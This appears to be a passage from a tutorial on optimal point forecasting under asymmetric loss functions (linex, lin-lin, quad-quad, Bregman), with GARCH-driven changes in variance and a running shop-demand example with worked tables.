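If the distribution is symmetric, M(lambda) equals M(-lambda) and the shift is zero. Otherwise, the variance terms in the expansion cancel, and the first remaining term is lambda² kappa3/6, which is also the skewness term of the ordinary linex shift. For the skewed demand described earlier, which has a long upper tail, the best forecast is 102.0, even though a shortage and a surplus of the same size cost the same.

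A symmetric loss can also move the best forecast below the mean. Under absolute error the best forecast is the median, which for the same skewed demand is 98.4. Because of the long upper tail, demand is usually somewhat below its mean and occasionally far above it. The double linex loss puts much more weight than absolute error on the rare large shortages, so its best forecast is above the mean. Squared error lies between the two, and its best forecast is always the mean.

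The two sides can also have different parameters. Tsionas, in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, gives the general form as

C(e) = exp(ae) + exp(-be) - (a - b)e - 2

where a and b now govern how fast costs grow on each side. The shift generally has to be found numerically. With a = 0.1, b = 0.05 and the shop's normal demand it is 3.4 units, less than the 5 under ordinary linex, because large surpluses now carry an exponential cost as well.

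### When no forecast is optimal

The linex formula assumes that M(lambda) is finite. For a normal outcome it always is, because the normal density falls faster than exp(lambda x) grows. Many other distributions have fatter tails. The Student-t density, for example, is bell-shaped like the normal, but far from the centre it falls only as a power of the distance. An exponential outgrows any power, so M(lambda) is infinite. The expected loss contains exp(-lambda s) M(lambda), so it is also infinite for every forecast.

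When every forecast has infinite expected loss, forecasts can sometimes still be ranked by the expected difference between their losses. Quad-quad loss, for example, has an infinite expectation if the outcome has a finite mean but an infinite variance. *Circular Expectiles* subtracts the loss of a fixed forecast before averaging, which makes the expectile well defined. Under linex loss, the infinite amounts do not cancel. Raising the forecast reduces the expected loss from shortages by an infinite amount and increases the expected loss from surpluses by only a finite amount, so a higher forecast is always better and no finite forecast is optimal.

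This can also happen with thinner tails. If demand is 90 plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean 10, M(lambda) is finite only for lambda below 0.1. The best shift is 3.9 units when lambda = 0.05, but no best shift exists when lambda = 0.1. If demand is lognormal, a common assumption for quantities that cannot be negative, no best shift exists for any positive lambda.

In practice demand has an upper limit, which makes M(lambda) finite again, but the limit may then determine the forecast. Take a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom (the number that sets how fat the tails are), scaled to the shop's mean and standard deviation. The best linex forecast is about 109 if demand cannot exceed 200 and about 150 if the limit is 300, although the two cases differ only in outcomes with a probability of about one in 40,000. Estimating M(lambda) from past data is also unreliable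 with tails like these, because a few extreme observations dominate the sample average of exp(lambda x), which tends to rise as the sample grows.

This problem affects Bayesian forecasts in particular. Zellner derived his shift for a given sigma², then replaced sigma² with an estimate. A forecaster who averages over the uncertainty about sigma², using the standard priors, gets a Student-t distribution for the outcome, which makes the expected linex loss infinite. Cain and Janssen had such distributions but treated them as normal, since with at least 123 degrees of freedom they were very close to it. This looks harmless for their purpose, because the infinite loss would come from the lower tail, where the distribution allows house prices below zero.

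Christoffersen and Diebold note that normality is crucial to their linex solution but not to the lin-lin one. Granger likewise warns that linex and double linex losses require a complete specification of the distribution. The table shows how much the shape matters among distributions that all have mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The skewed distributions are the gamma-based distribution and its mirror image. The Student-t distribution has five degrees of freedom and no upper limit.

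| Loss | Normal | Long upper tail | Long lower tail | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-lin, 3 to 1 | 106.7 | 105.5 | 107.3 | 105.6 |
| Quad-quad, 3 to 1 | 104.4 | 104.6 | 104.0 | 104.1 |
| Linex, lambda = 0.1 | 105.0 | 107.7 | 103.8 | none |
| Symmetric double linex, lambda = 0.1 | 100.0 | 102.0 | 98.0 | none |

A long upper tail raises the linex forecast but lowers the lin-lin one. With the standard deviation held fixed, a few very high outcomes account for much of the spread, so most of the others lie closer together and the 0.75 quantile moves towards the centre. Fat tails have the same effect on that quantile. They increase the lin-lin shift only when costs are very unequal. At 99 to 1, the shift is 26.1 units for this Student-t distribution and 23.3 for the normal. A forecaster who knows that demand has "more extreme values than usual" therefore also needs to know the loss to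 tell which way to adjust the forecast.

### Comparing the three losses

The next table gives the best forecast under each asymmetric loss for the running example with normally distributed demand. The other columns show how much more each forecast costs than the best one under the loss in that row.

| Loss | Best forecast | Forecast 100 | Forecast 104.4 | Forecast 105.0 | Forecast 106.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
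| Lin-lin, 3 to 1 | 106.7 | +26% | +3% | +2% | 0 |
| Quad-quad, 3 to 1 | 104.4 | +20% | 0 | under +1% | +5% |
| Linex, lambda = 0.1 | 105.0 | +30% | under +1% | 0 | +3% |

In this example, forecasting the mean is a much larger mistake than choosing the wrong asymmetric loss. The percentages are the same in any currency, because changing currency multiplies every cost by the same constant.

The order of the three forecasts is much less meaningful. The linex forecast falls between the other two only because lambda is 0.1; it would be 102.5 with lambda = 0.05 and 110 with lambda = 0.2. No value of lambda corresponds to "three times as much", because the cost ratio under linex changes with the size of the error. At lambda = 0.1, the ratio is 3 only for errors of about 16 units. Even lin-lin and quad-quad, which share the weights 3 and 1, describe different costs. The shop originally described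 a fixed cost for each missing or surplus unit, which is lin-lin loss, so its best forecast is 106.7.

A forecaster can choose lambda by deciding how cautious the forecast should be. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) describes this tuning for predictions of a flood's crest, where a more extreme lambda gives a higher and safer prediction. Tuning lambda does not show that linex is the right family of loss functions.

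Cain and Janssen made the three losses more comparable by fitting them all to the same estate agent's answers. For the typical house, this time using the agent's prior knowledge as well as the data, the best valuation was 2,030 dollars below the mean under lin-lin loss, 1,211 below under quad-quad and 740 below under linex. The agent found all three adjustments plausible, though the two smaller ones seemed somewhat small. The size of the shift therefore varied by a factor of almost three with the choice of loss, even though all three losses were fitted to one person's costs. The shift saved little money in this case because the agent's costs were only mildly unequal. Quoting the unadjusted mean would have raised the expected loss by about 3 per cent under lin-lin, 2 per cent under quad-quad and 1 per cent under linex.

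## What happens when uncertainty changes over time?

So far, the standard deviation of the shop's demand has been 10 every week. Suppose that four weeks in five are quiet, with a standard deviation of 5, and that in the fifth a street festival raises it to 20. Mean demand is 100 either way, and the shop knows the festival dates in advance. The average variance is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 400 = 100, so a manager who pools all past errors will still find a standard deviation of 10 and may keep adding 6.7 units to every forecast, which is too much in a quiet week and too little in a festival week.

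Econometricians call an outcome conditionally heteroskedastic if its variance, given what the forecaster knows, changes over time. This is common in economic and financial data, but not universal. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, looked for it in the errors of the median forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey. They found no sign of it for inflation between 1983 and 2003, but strong evidence for output growth between 1968 and 2001. A constant shift might therefore suit the inflation forecasts but not the output growth forecasts.

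### What the shift can depend on

Granger derived a constant shift by assuming a Gaussian process with constant variance. Christoffersen and Diebold relaxed this assumption in two steps, but still assumed that the loss depends only on the error.

Their Proposition 1 assumes that the outcome is normal given the forecaster's information, with a mean mu and a variance sigma² that may both change over time. The optimal forecast is then mu + s, where the shift s depends only on the loss function and sigma². The proof starts from the same substitution that explained Granger's constant. This removes mu and leaves E[C(x - s)], where x is the unforeseeable part of the outcome. Given the forecaster's information, x is normal with mean zero, so for a given loss function, the best s can change only if sigma² does.

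Proposition 2 drops the assumption of normality. The same substitution works, but the distribution of x may now change in other ways, such as by developing a longer upper tail. The shift then depends on the loss and on all the conditional moments of order two and above, including the variance and the third moment, which measures skewness. For some distributions, such as the lognormal, the moments do not determine the density, so it is safer to treat the shift as depending on everything about the distribution except its mean. The result also holds if one measures the shift from the median or another measure of location.

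So a shop with asymmetric costs needs a model of the variance to make a point forecast, whereas under squared error it would need one only to say how reliable the forecast was.

### A GARCH example

Festival dates are in the calendar, but uncertainty often rises without notice, after a surprise. The usual model for this is GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which Robert Engle introduced in a simpler form in 1982 and Tim Bollerslev extended in 1986. Its most popular version, GARCH(1,1), uses one past surprise and one past variance:

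next variance = omega + alpha × (latest surprise)² + beta × (latest variance)

The three parameters are positive constants, and a surprise is the outcome minus its conditional mean. *The Prediction Distribution of a GARCH(1,1) Process* (Abadir, Luati and Paruolo, 2018) calls this version the prototype and workhorse of the family. Large surprises tend to follow one another, and over a long period the outcomes have fatter tails than a normal distribution, even if each one is normal given the past.

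A GARCH process with a constant mean is white noise, so its values are uncorrelated. Under squared error, the best forecast is always the mean, and past values don't help. Christoffersen and Diebold chose GARCH(1,1) to illustrate their theory in 1994 because the same series is "non-trivially forecastable under asymmetric loss", and they used GARCH again in a 1996 article. Past values help predict how far the next value is likely to be from the mean, though not in which direction, and under asymmetric loss the best forecast depends on that distance.

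The shop can illustrate this on a small scale. Mean demand stays at 100, with omega = 10, alpha = 0.2 and beta = 0.7, so the long-run average variance is omega/(1 - alpha - beta) = 100. The table follows the shop for five weeks, starting with a week in which the variance is at this average and demand is only 70. Each week's forecasts use the lin-lin and linex formulas for a normal outcome with that week's variance.

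| Week | Variance | Standard deviation | Lin-lin forecast, 3 to 1 | Linex forecast, lambda = 0.1 | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 106.7 | 105.0 | 70 |
| 2 | 260 | 16.1 | 110.9 | 113.0 | 104 |
| 3 | 195 | 14.0 | 109.4 | 109.8 | 90 |
| 4 | 167 | 12.9 | 108.7 | 108.3 | 105 |
| 5 | 132 | 11.5 | 107.7 | 106.6 | |

Both forecasts go up after a week in which demand fell 30 units short of its mean. A week with demand of 130 would have raised them by the same amount, because the formula squares the surprise. The forecasts rise even after low demand because any large surprise makes a large shortage more likely next week, and shortages cost the shop more than surpluses. Abadir and colleagues also cover a variant of GARCH in which negative surprises can raise the variance more than positive ones. If they do, the low-demand week would raise the forecasts more than the high-demand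 one.

The forecast also depends on past demand through a squared term, even though the mean here is as simple as possible. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that the optimal forecast is therefore nonlinear in general, even when the conditional mean is linear.

### When the shift is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation

Proposition 1 does not determine how the shift varies with sigma. In his 1999 outline, Granger gave a simple answer for a large class of cases by combining a condition on the outcome with a condition on the loss.

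The outcome must follow a location-scale process:

y = mu + sigma z

Here mu and sigma may change with the forecaster's information. The shock z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its distribution never changes, though it need not be normal or even symmetric. The distribution of demand can therefore shift, widen or narrow, but its shape stays the same.

The loss must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every error by a positive number c multiplies every cost by the same factor:

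C(ce) = h(c) C(e)

For lin-lin loss h(c) = c, since errors twice as large cost twice as much, and for quad-quad loss h(c) = c².

Now measure the shift in standard deviations, by writing the forecast as f = mu + k sigma. The error is then

y - f = sigma z - k sigma = sigma (z - k)

and its expected cost is

E[C(sigma(z - k))] = h(sigma) E[C(z - k)]

The factor h(sigma) is positive and does not involve k, so it cannot affect which k is best. What remains, E[C(z - k)], contains neither mu nor sigma. The same k therefore minimises the expected cost at every date, and the optimal forecast is

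f = mu + k sigma, with k constant.

For the shop's 3-to-1 costs and normally distributed demand, k is 0.674 under lin-lin loss and 0.436 under quad-quad loss. Under lin-lin loss, the shop should add 3.4 units in a quiet week and 13.5 in a festival week.

Homogeneity is quite restrictive. Multiplying errors by c and then by d is the same as multiplying them by cd, so h(cd) = h(c)h(d). If the loss never falls as errors grow, h must be a power, h(c) = c^p. For a positive error e, C(e) = h(e)C(1), and the same reasoning applies to negative errors. Every such homogeneous loss therefore has the form a|e|^p for under-prediction and b|e|^p for over-prediction, with the same exponent p but possibly different weights. A cost with a natural size, such as a penalty that starts at 20 missing units, is not homogeneous.

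Patton and Timmermann prove that, because k is constant, the forecast is the same quantile of the predictive distribution at every date. This is because the probability that the outcome falls at or below the forecast equals the probability that z is at or below k. The result was already clear for lin-lin loss, but it is new for quad-quad loss. With quad-quad weights of 3 and 1 and normal demand, the shop should always forecast the 0.67 quantile. Patton and Timmermann use the result to build tests of optimality when nobody knows the forecaster's loss.

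It also makes the method easy to apply. A forecaster can divide each past surprise by the standard deviation predicted for it, then choose the k with the lowest average loss on these standardised surprises. Under 3-to-1 lin-lin loss, k is their 0.75 quantile. Granger recommends first checking that the standardised surprises are independent of what the forecaster knew, and finding their actual distribution rather than assuming it is normal.

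In finance, the mean may be proportional to the standard deviation, because investors expect a higher return for bearing more risk. Patton and Timmermann also consider this case. If the mean is m times sigma, the optimal forecast is (m + k) sigma. When over-prediction is the worse error, k may be negative. If k equals -m, the best forecast of the return is zero every day, however much the expected return and the risk vary.

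When the shape of z changes over time, the forecast is still mu + k sigma, but k varies with the shape. If festival weeks had a long upper tail as well as a larger spread, the shop would need a separate k for them. The lin-lin forecast would still be the 0.75 quantile, but that quantile would no longer be 0.674 standard deviations above the mean.

### Why linex is different

Linex loss is not homogeneous. Doubling a shortage roughly quadruples the loss when the shortage is small, and multiplies it by far more when the shortage is large. If the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20, the lin-lin shift also doubles, from 6.7 to 13.5 units. The linex shift for a normal outcome is lambda sigma²/2, so with lambda = 0.1 it quadruples from 5 to 20 units.

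The linex shift is lambda sigma/2 standard deviations, which grows with sigma. The forecast is therefore about the 0.60 quantile in weeks when the standard deviation is 5, the 0.69 quantile when it is 10 and the 0.84 quantile when it is 20. When the spread is larger, more of the possible shortages fall where the exponential is steep, so the shop accepts more frequent surpluses to avoid those shortages.

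This gives the shop a way to find out which kind of loss it has. Suppose a festival week is twice as uncertain as an ordinary week. A manager who would double the safety margin has costs that fit lin-lin or quad-quad loss, while one who would quadruple it has costs more like linex. Forecasts for a single week could not separate lin-lin from linex, since a suitable lambda reproduces any lin-lin shift when sigma is fixed (lambda = 0.135 gives 6.7 units at a standard deviation of 10).

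The difference also affects how much the forecaster has to model. Granger warns that linex loss requires the complete distribution, but he writes that a location-scale model should produce a relevant forecast for homogeneous losses.

### What a constant shift costs

A forecaster who ignores changes in variance can still correct for unequal costs with one constant. Christoffersen and Diebold call the result the pseudo-optimal forecast. It takes the formula for a normal outcome and inserts the average variance, here written V, instead of the current variance sigma². Under linex loss, its expected cost in a period with variance sigma² is

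exp[lambda²(sigma² - V)/2] + lambda² V/2 - 1

The optimal forecast and the plain mean still have expected losses of lambda² sigma²/2 and exp(lambda² sigma²/2) - 1, respectively. The optimal forecast never does worse than the plain mean or the constant shift, but neither of those two is always better than the other. With lambda = 1 and V = 1, and writing u for exp(sigma²/2), the mean has an expected loss of u - 1 and the constant shift has 0.607u - 0.5. These are equal when u is about 1.27, a variance of about 0.48. Below that variance, the plain mean has the lower expected loss, because the best shift in calm periods is close to zero and a constant that suits average conditions overshoots it by too much.

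The same comparison applies to the shop, because lambda² V is also 1 when lambda = 0.1 and V = 100. Under linex loss, the mean beats the constant shift of 5 units when the standard deviation is below about 6.9. Under lin-lin loss, the 1997 formulas give a threshold of about 4.6. The next table shows the expected cost of each forecast in quiet and festival weeks, and the average over both.

| Loss | Forecast | Quiet week | Festival week | Average |
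|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-lin, 3 to 1 | Mean | 8.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| | Constant shift of 6.7 | 7.6 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| | Shift of 3.4 or 13.5 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 10.2 |
| Linex, lambda = 0.1 | Mean | 0.133 | 6.389 | 1.384 |
| | Constant shift of 5 | 0.187 | 3.982 | 0.946 |
| | Shift of 1.25 or 20 | 0.125 | 2.000 | 0.500 |

Under lin-lin loss, the constant shift achieves about half of the possible saving over predicting the mean. Ignoring the changes in variance costs more under linex loss, where the average cost with a constant shift is nearly twice the minimum. Almost all of that excess comes from festival weeks, when the shop adds 5 units instead of the 20 it should.

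A different constant shift can do better than the pseudo-optimal forecast. Across all weeks, demand follows a mixture of two normal distributions, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution with the same variance. Under lin-lin loss, the best constant is the 0.75 quantile of that mixture, a shift of only 4.1 units, and it lowers the average cost to 10.8. Under linex loss, the best constant is 8.7 units, larger than the normal formula suggests, and the average cost is 0.87. A forecaster who tried out constants on past errors, as Granger originally advised, would find values close to these. The tuned lin-lin constant achieves about three-quarters of the possible saving, so a shop with such costs might reasonably decide that a variance model was not worth the trouble.

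Using the average variance in the normal formula can cost more than predicting the mean when the variance changes are extreme. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in 99 weeks out of 100, and 99.5 in the remaining week. The average variance is again about 100, so the formula adds 6.7 units under lin-lin loss. The average cost is 8.2, against 3.2 for predicting the mean, because in nearly every week the shop buys almost seven units it doesn't need.

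### Forecasting more than one period ahead

The rule f = mu + k sigma may hold for next week and fail for the week after. In his 1999 outline Granger considers an outcome that carries over part of each earlier shock. With the carry-over of 0.6 from the earlier two-week example, the error in a forecast of the mean is

sigma2 z2 + 0.6 sigma1 z1

where sigma1 and sigma2 are the standard deviations of the two weeks and z1 and z2 are the shocks. In general one cannot write this sum as a known scale times a shock of fixed shape. If z is skewed, for example, the skewness of the sum depends on the relative sizes of sigma1 and sigma2, so it differs between a quiet week followed by a festival and two quiet weeks.

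Granger adds that the process stays location-scale at longer horizons if the shocks are normal. That is correct for the festival calendar, where the shop already knows both standard deviations, because a weighted sum of independent normal shocks is normal. But it does not hold for GARCH. There sigma2 depends on next week's surprise, which has not happened yet:

sigma2² = omega + beta sigma1² + alpha sigma1² z1²

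Even when nothing carries over into the mean, demand two weeks ahead is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. Its tails are fatter than normal, by an amount that depends on sigma1. Christoffersen and Diebold therefore apply Proposition 1 to GARCH processes with normal shocks only one step ahead. Patton and Timmermann let k differ between horizons, but they also need the distribution at each horizon to keep the same shape over time. A GARCH process does not strictly meet that condition beyond one step.

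How much this matters depends on alpha and beta. Abadir and colleagues derived the exact density of a GARCH(1,1) outcome several steps ahead, which earlier researchers had approximated or simulated. They found it close to normal when beta is large relative to alpha, as is typical in applications, and far from normal when beta is small relative to alpha. In their 2018 version, they took this as some support for the common practice of using a normal density. In the abstract of the published article, *GARCH density and functional forecasts* (Abadir, Luati and Paruolo, 2023), they instead stress that the density, while symmetric, can be far from normal.

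For the shop's parameters, the practice is harmless under lin-lin loss. The best k two weeks ahead is about 0.66, whether next week's variance is 100 or 260, compared with 0.674 for next week. But no single k is right in a case that Abadir and colleagues plot, with alpha = 0.85 and beta = 0.1. There, the best k two steps ahead is about 0.62 when next period's variance is as low as it can be and about 0.46 when it is very high.

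Linex loss has a worse problem. Two weeks ahead, the average of exp(lambda x) is

M(lambda) = exp[lambda²(omega + beta sigma1²)/2] / √(1 - lambda² alpha sigma1²)

which is finite only if lambda² alpha sigma1² is below 1. With lambda = 0.1 and alpha = 0.2, next week's variance must be below 500. When it is 260, the best shift is 13.3 units, while the formula lambda sigma²/2 with the expected variance of 244 gives 12.2. After a surprise of about 46 units in an average week, the variance reaches 500 and there is no optimal forecast for two weeks ahead.

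Three weeks ahead, an optimal forecast never exists. The condition then applies to the variance of the second week, which has no upper limit because it rises with the square of a normal shock. This variance always has some chance of breaking the condition, so M(lambda) is infinite for any positive lambda. The optimal linex forecast of a GARCH process with normal shocks therefore exists for one step ahead, sometimes for two and never for more. A forecaster who inserts a long-range variance forecast into lambda sigma²/2 will still get a number, but it does not minimise the expected loss.

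The size of the lin-lin shift also changes with the horizon, because the expected variance drifts back to its long-run average. *Forecasting Conditional Volatility from ARCH Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows that the gap between the two is multiplied by alpha + beta each period, which is 0.9 in the shop's case. After the week with demand of 70, the expected variance is 260 for the next week, 244 for the one after and 162 for the tenth. For distant weeks the best shift is nearly constant again, but its size depends on the fat-tailed long-run distribution.

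Forecasters have several ways to approximate the distribution at longer horizons. *Prediction in dynamic models with time-dependent conditional variances* (Bollerslev and Baillie, 1992) derives formulas for the moments of the prediction error and uses them to correct the quantiles of the normal distribution, through a series called the Cornish-Fisher expansion. The corrected quantiles were meant for prediction intervals, but they can also serve as lin-lin forecasts. For wind power, *Approaches for multi-step density forecasts with application to aggregated wind power* (2010) first uses a model with normal shocks to find the mean and variance at each horizon, then approximates the density by a function with one parameter for location and one for scale. If these parameters only shift and stretch the density, the k sigma rule applies again as an approximation, with a separate k for each horizon.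 Forecasters can also simulate many future paths of demand and choose the forecast with the lowest average cost across them, though under linex loss the average would not converge where the true expectation is infinite.

### Losses without a formula

Most loss functions have no closed-form solution like those for lin-lin and linex. For these, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) propose a series approximation. Suppose first that the outcome is normal given the information, so that the optimal forecast is some unknown smooth function of mu and sigma². Near the average values of the two, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

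f ≈ b0 + b1 mu + b2 sigma² + b3 mu² + b4 sigma⁴ + b5 mu sigma²

The forecaster finds the coefficients by simulating a very long series from the model, computing mu and sigma² at each date, and choosing the b's that minimize the average loss over the series. By their Proposition 3, the fitted forecast converges to the best one of this form as the simulated series grows, if some regularity conditions hold, including that there is a single best set of coefficients.

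This approach does not require the loss to depend only on the error. When the loss does depend only on the error, Proposition 1 sets b1 = 1 and b3 = b5 = 0, leaving only the terms in the variance. For linex loss the approximation is exact, with b2 = lambda/2 and b0 = b4 = 0. For other losses, the best forecast of the chosen form may still be some way from the optimal one. The lin-lin shift is proportional to the square root of the variance, which a quadratic approximates well only over a limited range. For example, the Taylor expansion around a variance of 100 gives a shift of 9.3 units when the variance is 400, but the correct shift is 13.5. Fitting the coefficients to the simulated losses reduces such gaps. The paper suggests adding higher-order terms where needed, and conditional skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) when the outcome is not normal.

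Christoffersen and Diebold's 1996 article *Further Results on Forecasting and Model Selection Under Asymmetric Loss* describes another method, which approximates the loss function instead of the forecast. It replaces the loss curve with connected straight segments. Each segment has a constant slope, so the first-order condition involves only each slope multiplied by the probability that the error falls in that segment. A computer can solve this for any distribution whose cumulative probabilities it can calculate, and adding more segments brings the approximation closer to the original curve.

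Some real costs come in segments anyway. Suppose that each missing unit costs the shop 3 up to a shortage of 20 units and 9 beyond that, because regular customers begin to leave, while each surplus unit still costs 1. The first-order condition is

3 × P(shortage of up to 20) + 9 × P(shortage above 20) = 1 × P(surplus)

With normal demand and a standard deviation of 10, the best shift is 6.9 units, barely more than the 6.7 under plain 3-to-1 costs, because a shortage of more than 20 units is very unlikely at that forecast. With a standard deviation of 20, the best shift is 16.8 units, compared with 13.5 under the plain costs. Doubling the standard deviation more than doubles the best shift because the shortage at which customers leave stays at 20 units.

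## Can loss be asymmetric and the mean still be the best forecast?

In a September 2014 blog post, *Prelude to a Mind-Blowing Result*, Francis Diebold declared false the rule that the best forecast differs from the mean when errors in one direction bring larger losses. He called it a folk theorem. The results so far suggest this rule, and econometricians have often stated it. Christoffersen and Diebold gave as a key theme of their own work that "the conditionally optimal forecast is biased under asymmetric loss".

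Diebold gave the reason a week later in *A Mind-Blowing Optimal Prediction Result* (2014). The mean is optimal under a family of loss functions, many of which are highly asymmetric. The statistician Leonard Savage had described this family in 1971, but Diebold thought econometricians had hardly noticed it until Andrew Patton circulated a paper on it in 2014.

### Bregman loss

The family takes its name from Lev Bregman, who used it in 1967 in work on convex programming. To build a member, choose any strictly convex curve B(x). The cost of forecasting f when the outcome is y is then

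L(f, y) = B(y) - B(f) - B'(f)(y - f)

where B' is the slope of the curve. On a graph, this is the vertical gap at y between the curve and the straight line that touches it at f. The gap is zero when the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. Choosing B(x) = x² gives squared error.

To find the best forecast, differentiate the loss with respect to f. Two terms in B'(f) cancel, leaving -B''(f)(y - f), where B'' is the second derivative of B. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the first-order condition:

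B''(f)(mu - f) = 0

If B'' is positive everywhere, the only solution is f = mu. The rest of the distribution has dropped out, just as it does under squared error. One can also split the expected loss into two parts:

E[L(f, y)] = (E[B(y)] - B(mu)) + L(f, mu)

The forecaster cannot change the first part, and the second is zero only when f equals mu. For squared error, the two parts are sigma² and (mu - f)².

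### An asymmetric loss that gives the mean

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, uses what he calls exponential Bregman loss, with B(x) = 2 exp(lambda x)/lambda². If lambda is 1 and the outcome is 0, a forecast of 1 has a loss of 2, and a forecast of -1 has a loss of 2 - 4/exp(1), or about 0.53. Over-predicting by one unit therefore gives almost four times the loss of under-predicting by one unit.

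The mean is still the best forecast. If the outcome is 0 or 2 with equal probability, forecasting the mean, 1, has an expected loss of 2.95, compared with 3.44 for a forecast of 0.5 and 3.91 for a forecast of 1.5.

Patton remarks that this loss resembles linex, since both have a linear and an exponential term. Rewriting it in terms of the forecast error e makes the connection exact:

L(f, y) = (2/lambda²) × exp(lambda f) × [exp(lambda e) - lambda e - 1]

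The square bracket is linex loss, which Patton's loss multiplies by a factor that grows with the forecast. When lambda is positive, the best forecast under linex loss alone is above the mean. The extra factor increases the loss from high forecasts, and the two effects cancel, so the mean is the best forecast.

The table shows this for the shop's normal demand. Lambda is 0.1. The factor is scaled to equal 1 at a forecast of 100, which does not affect the comparison.

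| Forecast | Expected linex loss | Extra factor | Expected exponential Bregman loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 105 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| 110 | 0.61 | 2.72 | 1.65 |

The two losses also differ when demand has fat tails. If demand follows a Student-t distribution, expected linex loss is infinite for every forecast, so the shop has no optimal one. Expected exponential Bregman loss is infinite too, but the infinite part, E[B(y)], is the same for every forecast. The difference between the losses of two forecasts is linear in the outcome, so its expectation is finite, and the mean is still the best forecast by this comparison.

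### Asymmetric in what sense?

In a third post, *Intuition for Prediction Under Bregman Loss* (2014), Diebold conjectured that Bregman loss is not asymmetric under an appropriate definition. Patton's graphs hold the outcome fixed and vary the forecast. Diebold thought a complete treatment should cover all outcomes, but he left the definition open.

A small calculation supports him. With lambda = 1, compare errors of one unit around a fixed outcome of 0 with errors of one unit around a fixed forecast of 0:

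| | Forecast one unit too high | Forecast one unit too low |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome fixed at 0 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| Forecast fixed at 0 | 0.74 | 1.44 |

The loss is larger for over-prediction in the first row and for under-prediction in the second. This is because Bregman loss sums, over every value t between the forecast and the outcome, the distance from t to the outcome multiplied by a weight B''(t). In Patton's example the weight rises with t, so errors that span higher values produce larger losses. These are the over-predictions in the first row, where the outcome is 0, and the under-predictions in the second, where the forecast is 0.

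To decide whether to move a forecast f, a forecaster needs to compare the slopes of the loss at f for outcomes above and below it. For a Bregman loss, the slope is -B''(f) times the error, which is the outcome minus f. Outcomes ten units above and ten units below f therefore give slopes of equal size and opposite sign. Every Bregman loss is symmetric in this sense, which is why the slopes average to zero when the forecast is the mean.

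The asymmetry still matters when the forecaster cannot report the mean. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, give the example of an analyst who must recommend buying, holding or selling a share and cannot choose anything in between. Suppose the outcome is 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the forecast must also be 0 or 2. The better forecast is 2 under squared error, but 0 under exponential Bregman loss with lambda = 1, where the expected loss is 5.3 for a forecast of 0 and 6.7 for a forecast of 2. If the forecaster could report any number, the best forecast under both losses would be the mean, 1.2.

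### Why Granger's results still hold

Diebold's post states that the mean is optimal "if and only if" the loss belongs to the Bregman family. The derivation above proves the "if" direction. Gneiting explains the "only if" direction with an argument that goes back to Kent Osband's unpublished 1985 work.

For any forecast f, one outcome below it and one above it, we can choose probabilities for the two outcomes that make f the mean. If the mean is always optimal, the slopes of the loss with respect to f at the two outcomes, weighted by these probabilities, must sum to zero. The errors also sum to zero under these weights because f is the mean, so the slopes must be proportional to the errors. Since this holds for every such pair of outcomes, the slope must equal the error times a factor that depends only on f. Calling that factor -B''(f) and integrating gives the Bregman formula. The proof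 needs only mild conditions, mainly that the loss is smooth in the forecast wherever the forecast differs from the outcome.

The "only if" holds only when the mean has to be optimal for a wide range of distributions. Lieli and colleagues require "a sufficiently rich set of distributions". For a single distribution, many other losses also make the mean the best forecast. Absolute error does so for a normal outcome, as Diebold pointed out in the first post, and Granger's 1969 theorems cover many more symmetric cases. An asymmetric loss can also do so by coincidence. For example, the shop's best forecast under lin-lin loss, the 0.75 quantile, would equal the mean if demand were lognormal and its logarithm had a standard deviation of 1.35.

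Savage's other result settles the apparent conflict with Granger: apart from a constant multiple, squared error is the only Bregman loss that depends on the error alone. To see why, suppose that a Bregman loss can be written as C(e). Its slope with respect to the forecast is then -C'(e), so

C'(e) = B''(f) e

for every forecast and every error. The left side does not contain f, so B'' must be a constant, and C(e) is a multiple of e².

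Granger (1969) and Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) assumed that loss depends only on the error. Under that assumption, squared error is the only loss for which the mean is the best forecast for every distribution. Savage's result shows that linex and lin-lin must lie outside the Bregman family, although Diebold wrote that it "just happens" that they do. The shop's costs of 3 per missing unit and 1 per surplus unit apply at every level of demand, so it should still order 106.7 units.

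The history of least squares has a close parallel. When Gauss derived the normal distribution from the arithmetic mean, he assumed that the probability of an observation depends only on its distance from the true value. Gneiting notes that John Maynard Keynes worked on the same problem in 1911 and derived the Bregman formula, which allows many distributions besides the normal.

### Loss functions that suit a target

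Many losses share the mean as their optimal forecast, and the same is true of other quantities. Allan Murphy and Harald Daan called such losses "consistent" in 1985, and Gneiting made the term precise. A loss function is consistent for a target, such as the mean or a quantile, if forecasting the target minimises the expected loss for every distribution in some stated class. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. The Bregman losses are the ones consistent for the mean.

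For quantiles, the corresponding family is generalised piecewise linear loss, or GPL:

L(f, y) = (1 - alpha)[g(f) - g(y)] if the forecast is at or above the outcome, and alpha[g(y) - g(f)] if it is below

Here alpha is the quantile level and g is any strictly increasing function. This is lin-lin loss if g(x) = x, and lin-lin loss on a transformed scale otherwise. An increasing transformation does not change which outcomes lie below the forecast, so if the shop's costs were 3 to 1 in the logarithm of demand, its best forecast would still be the 0.75 quantile, 106.7.

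Lin-lin is the only GPL loss that depends on the error alone, just as squared error is the only such Bregman loss. Fissler and Ziegel (2017), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, show that requirements of this kind often leave a single loss for a one-number target, apart from differences that do not matter for the forecast. A user who wants the loss to stay the same when both forecast and outcome rise by 100 therefore has little choice left. (For expectiles, the consistent losses are Bregman losses with different weights on the two sides.)

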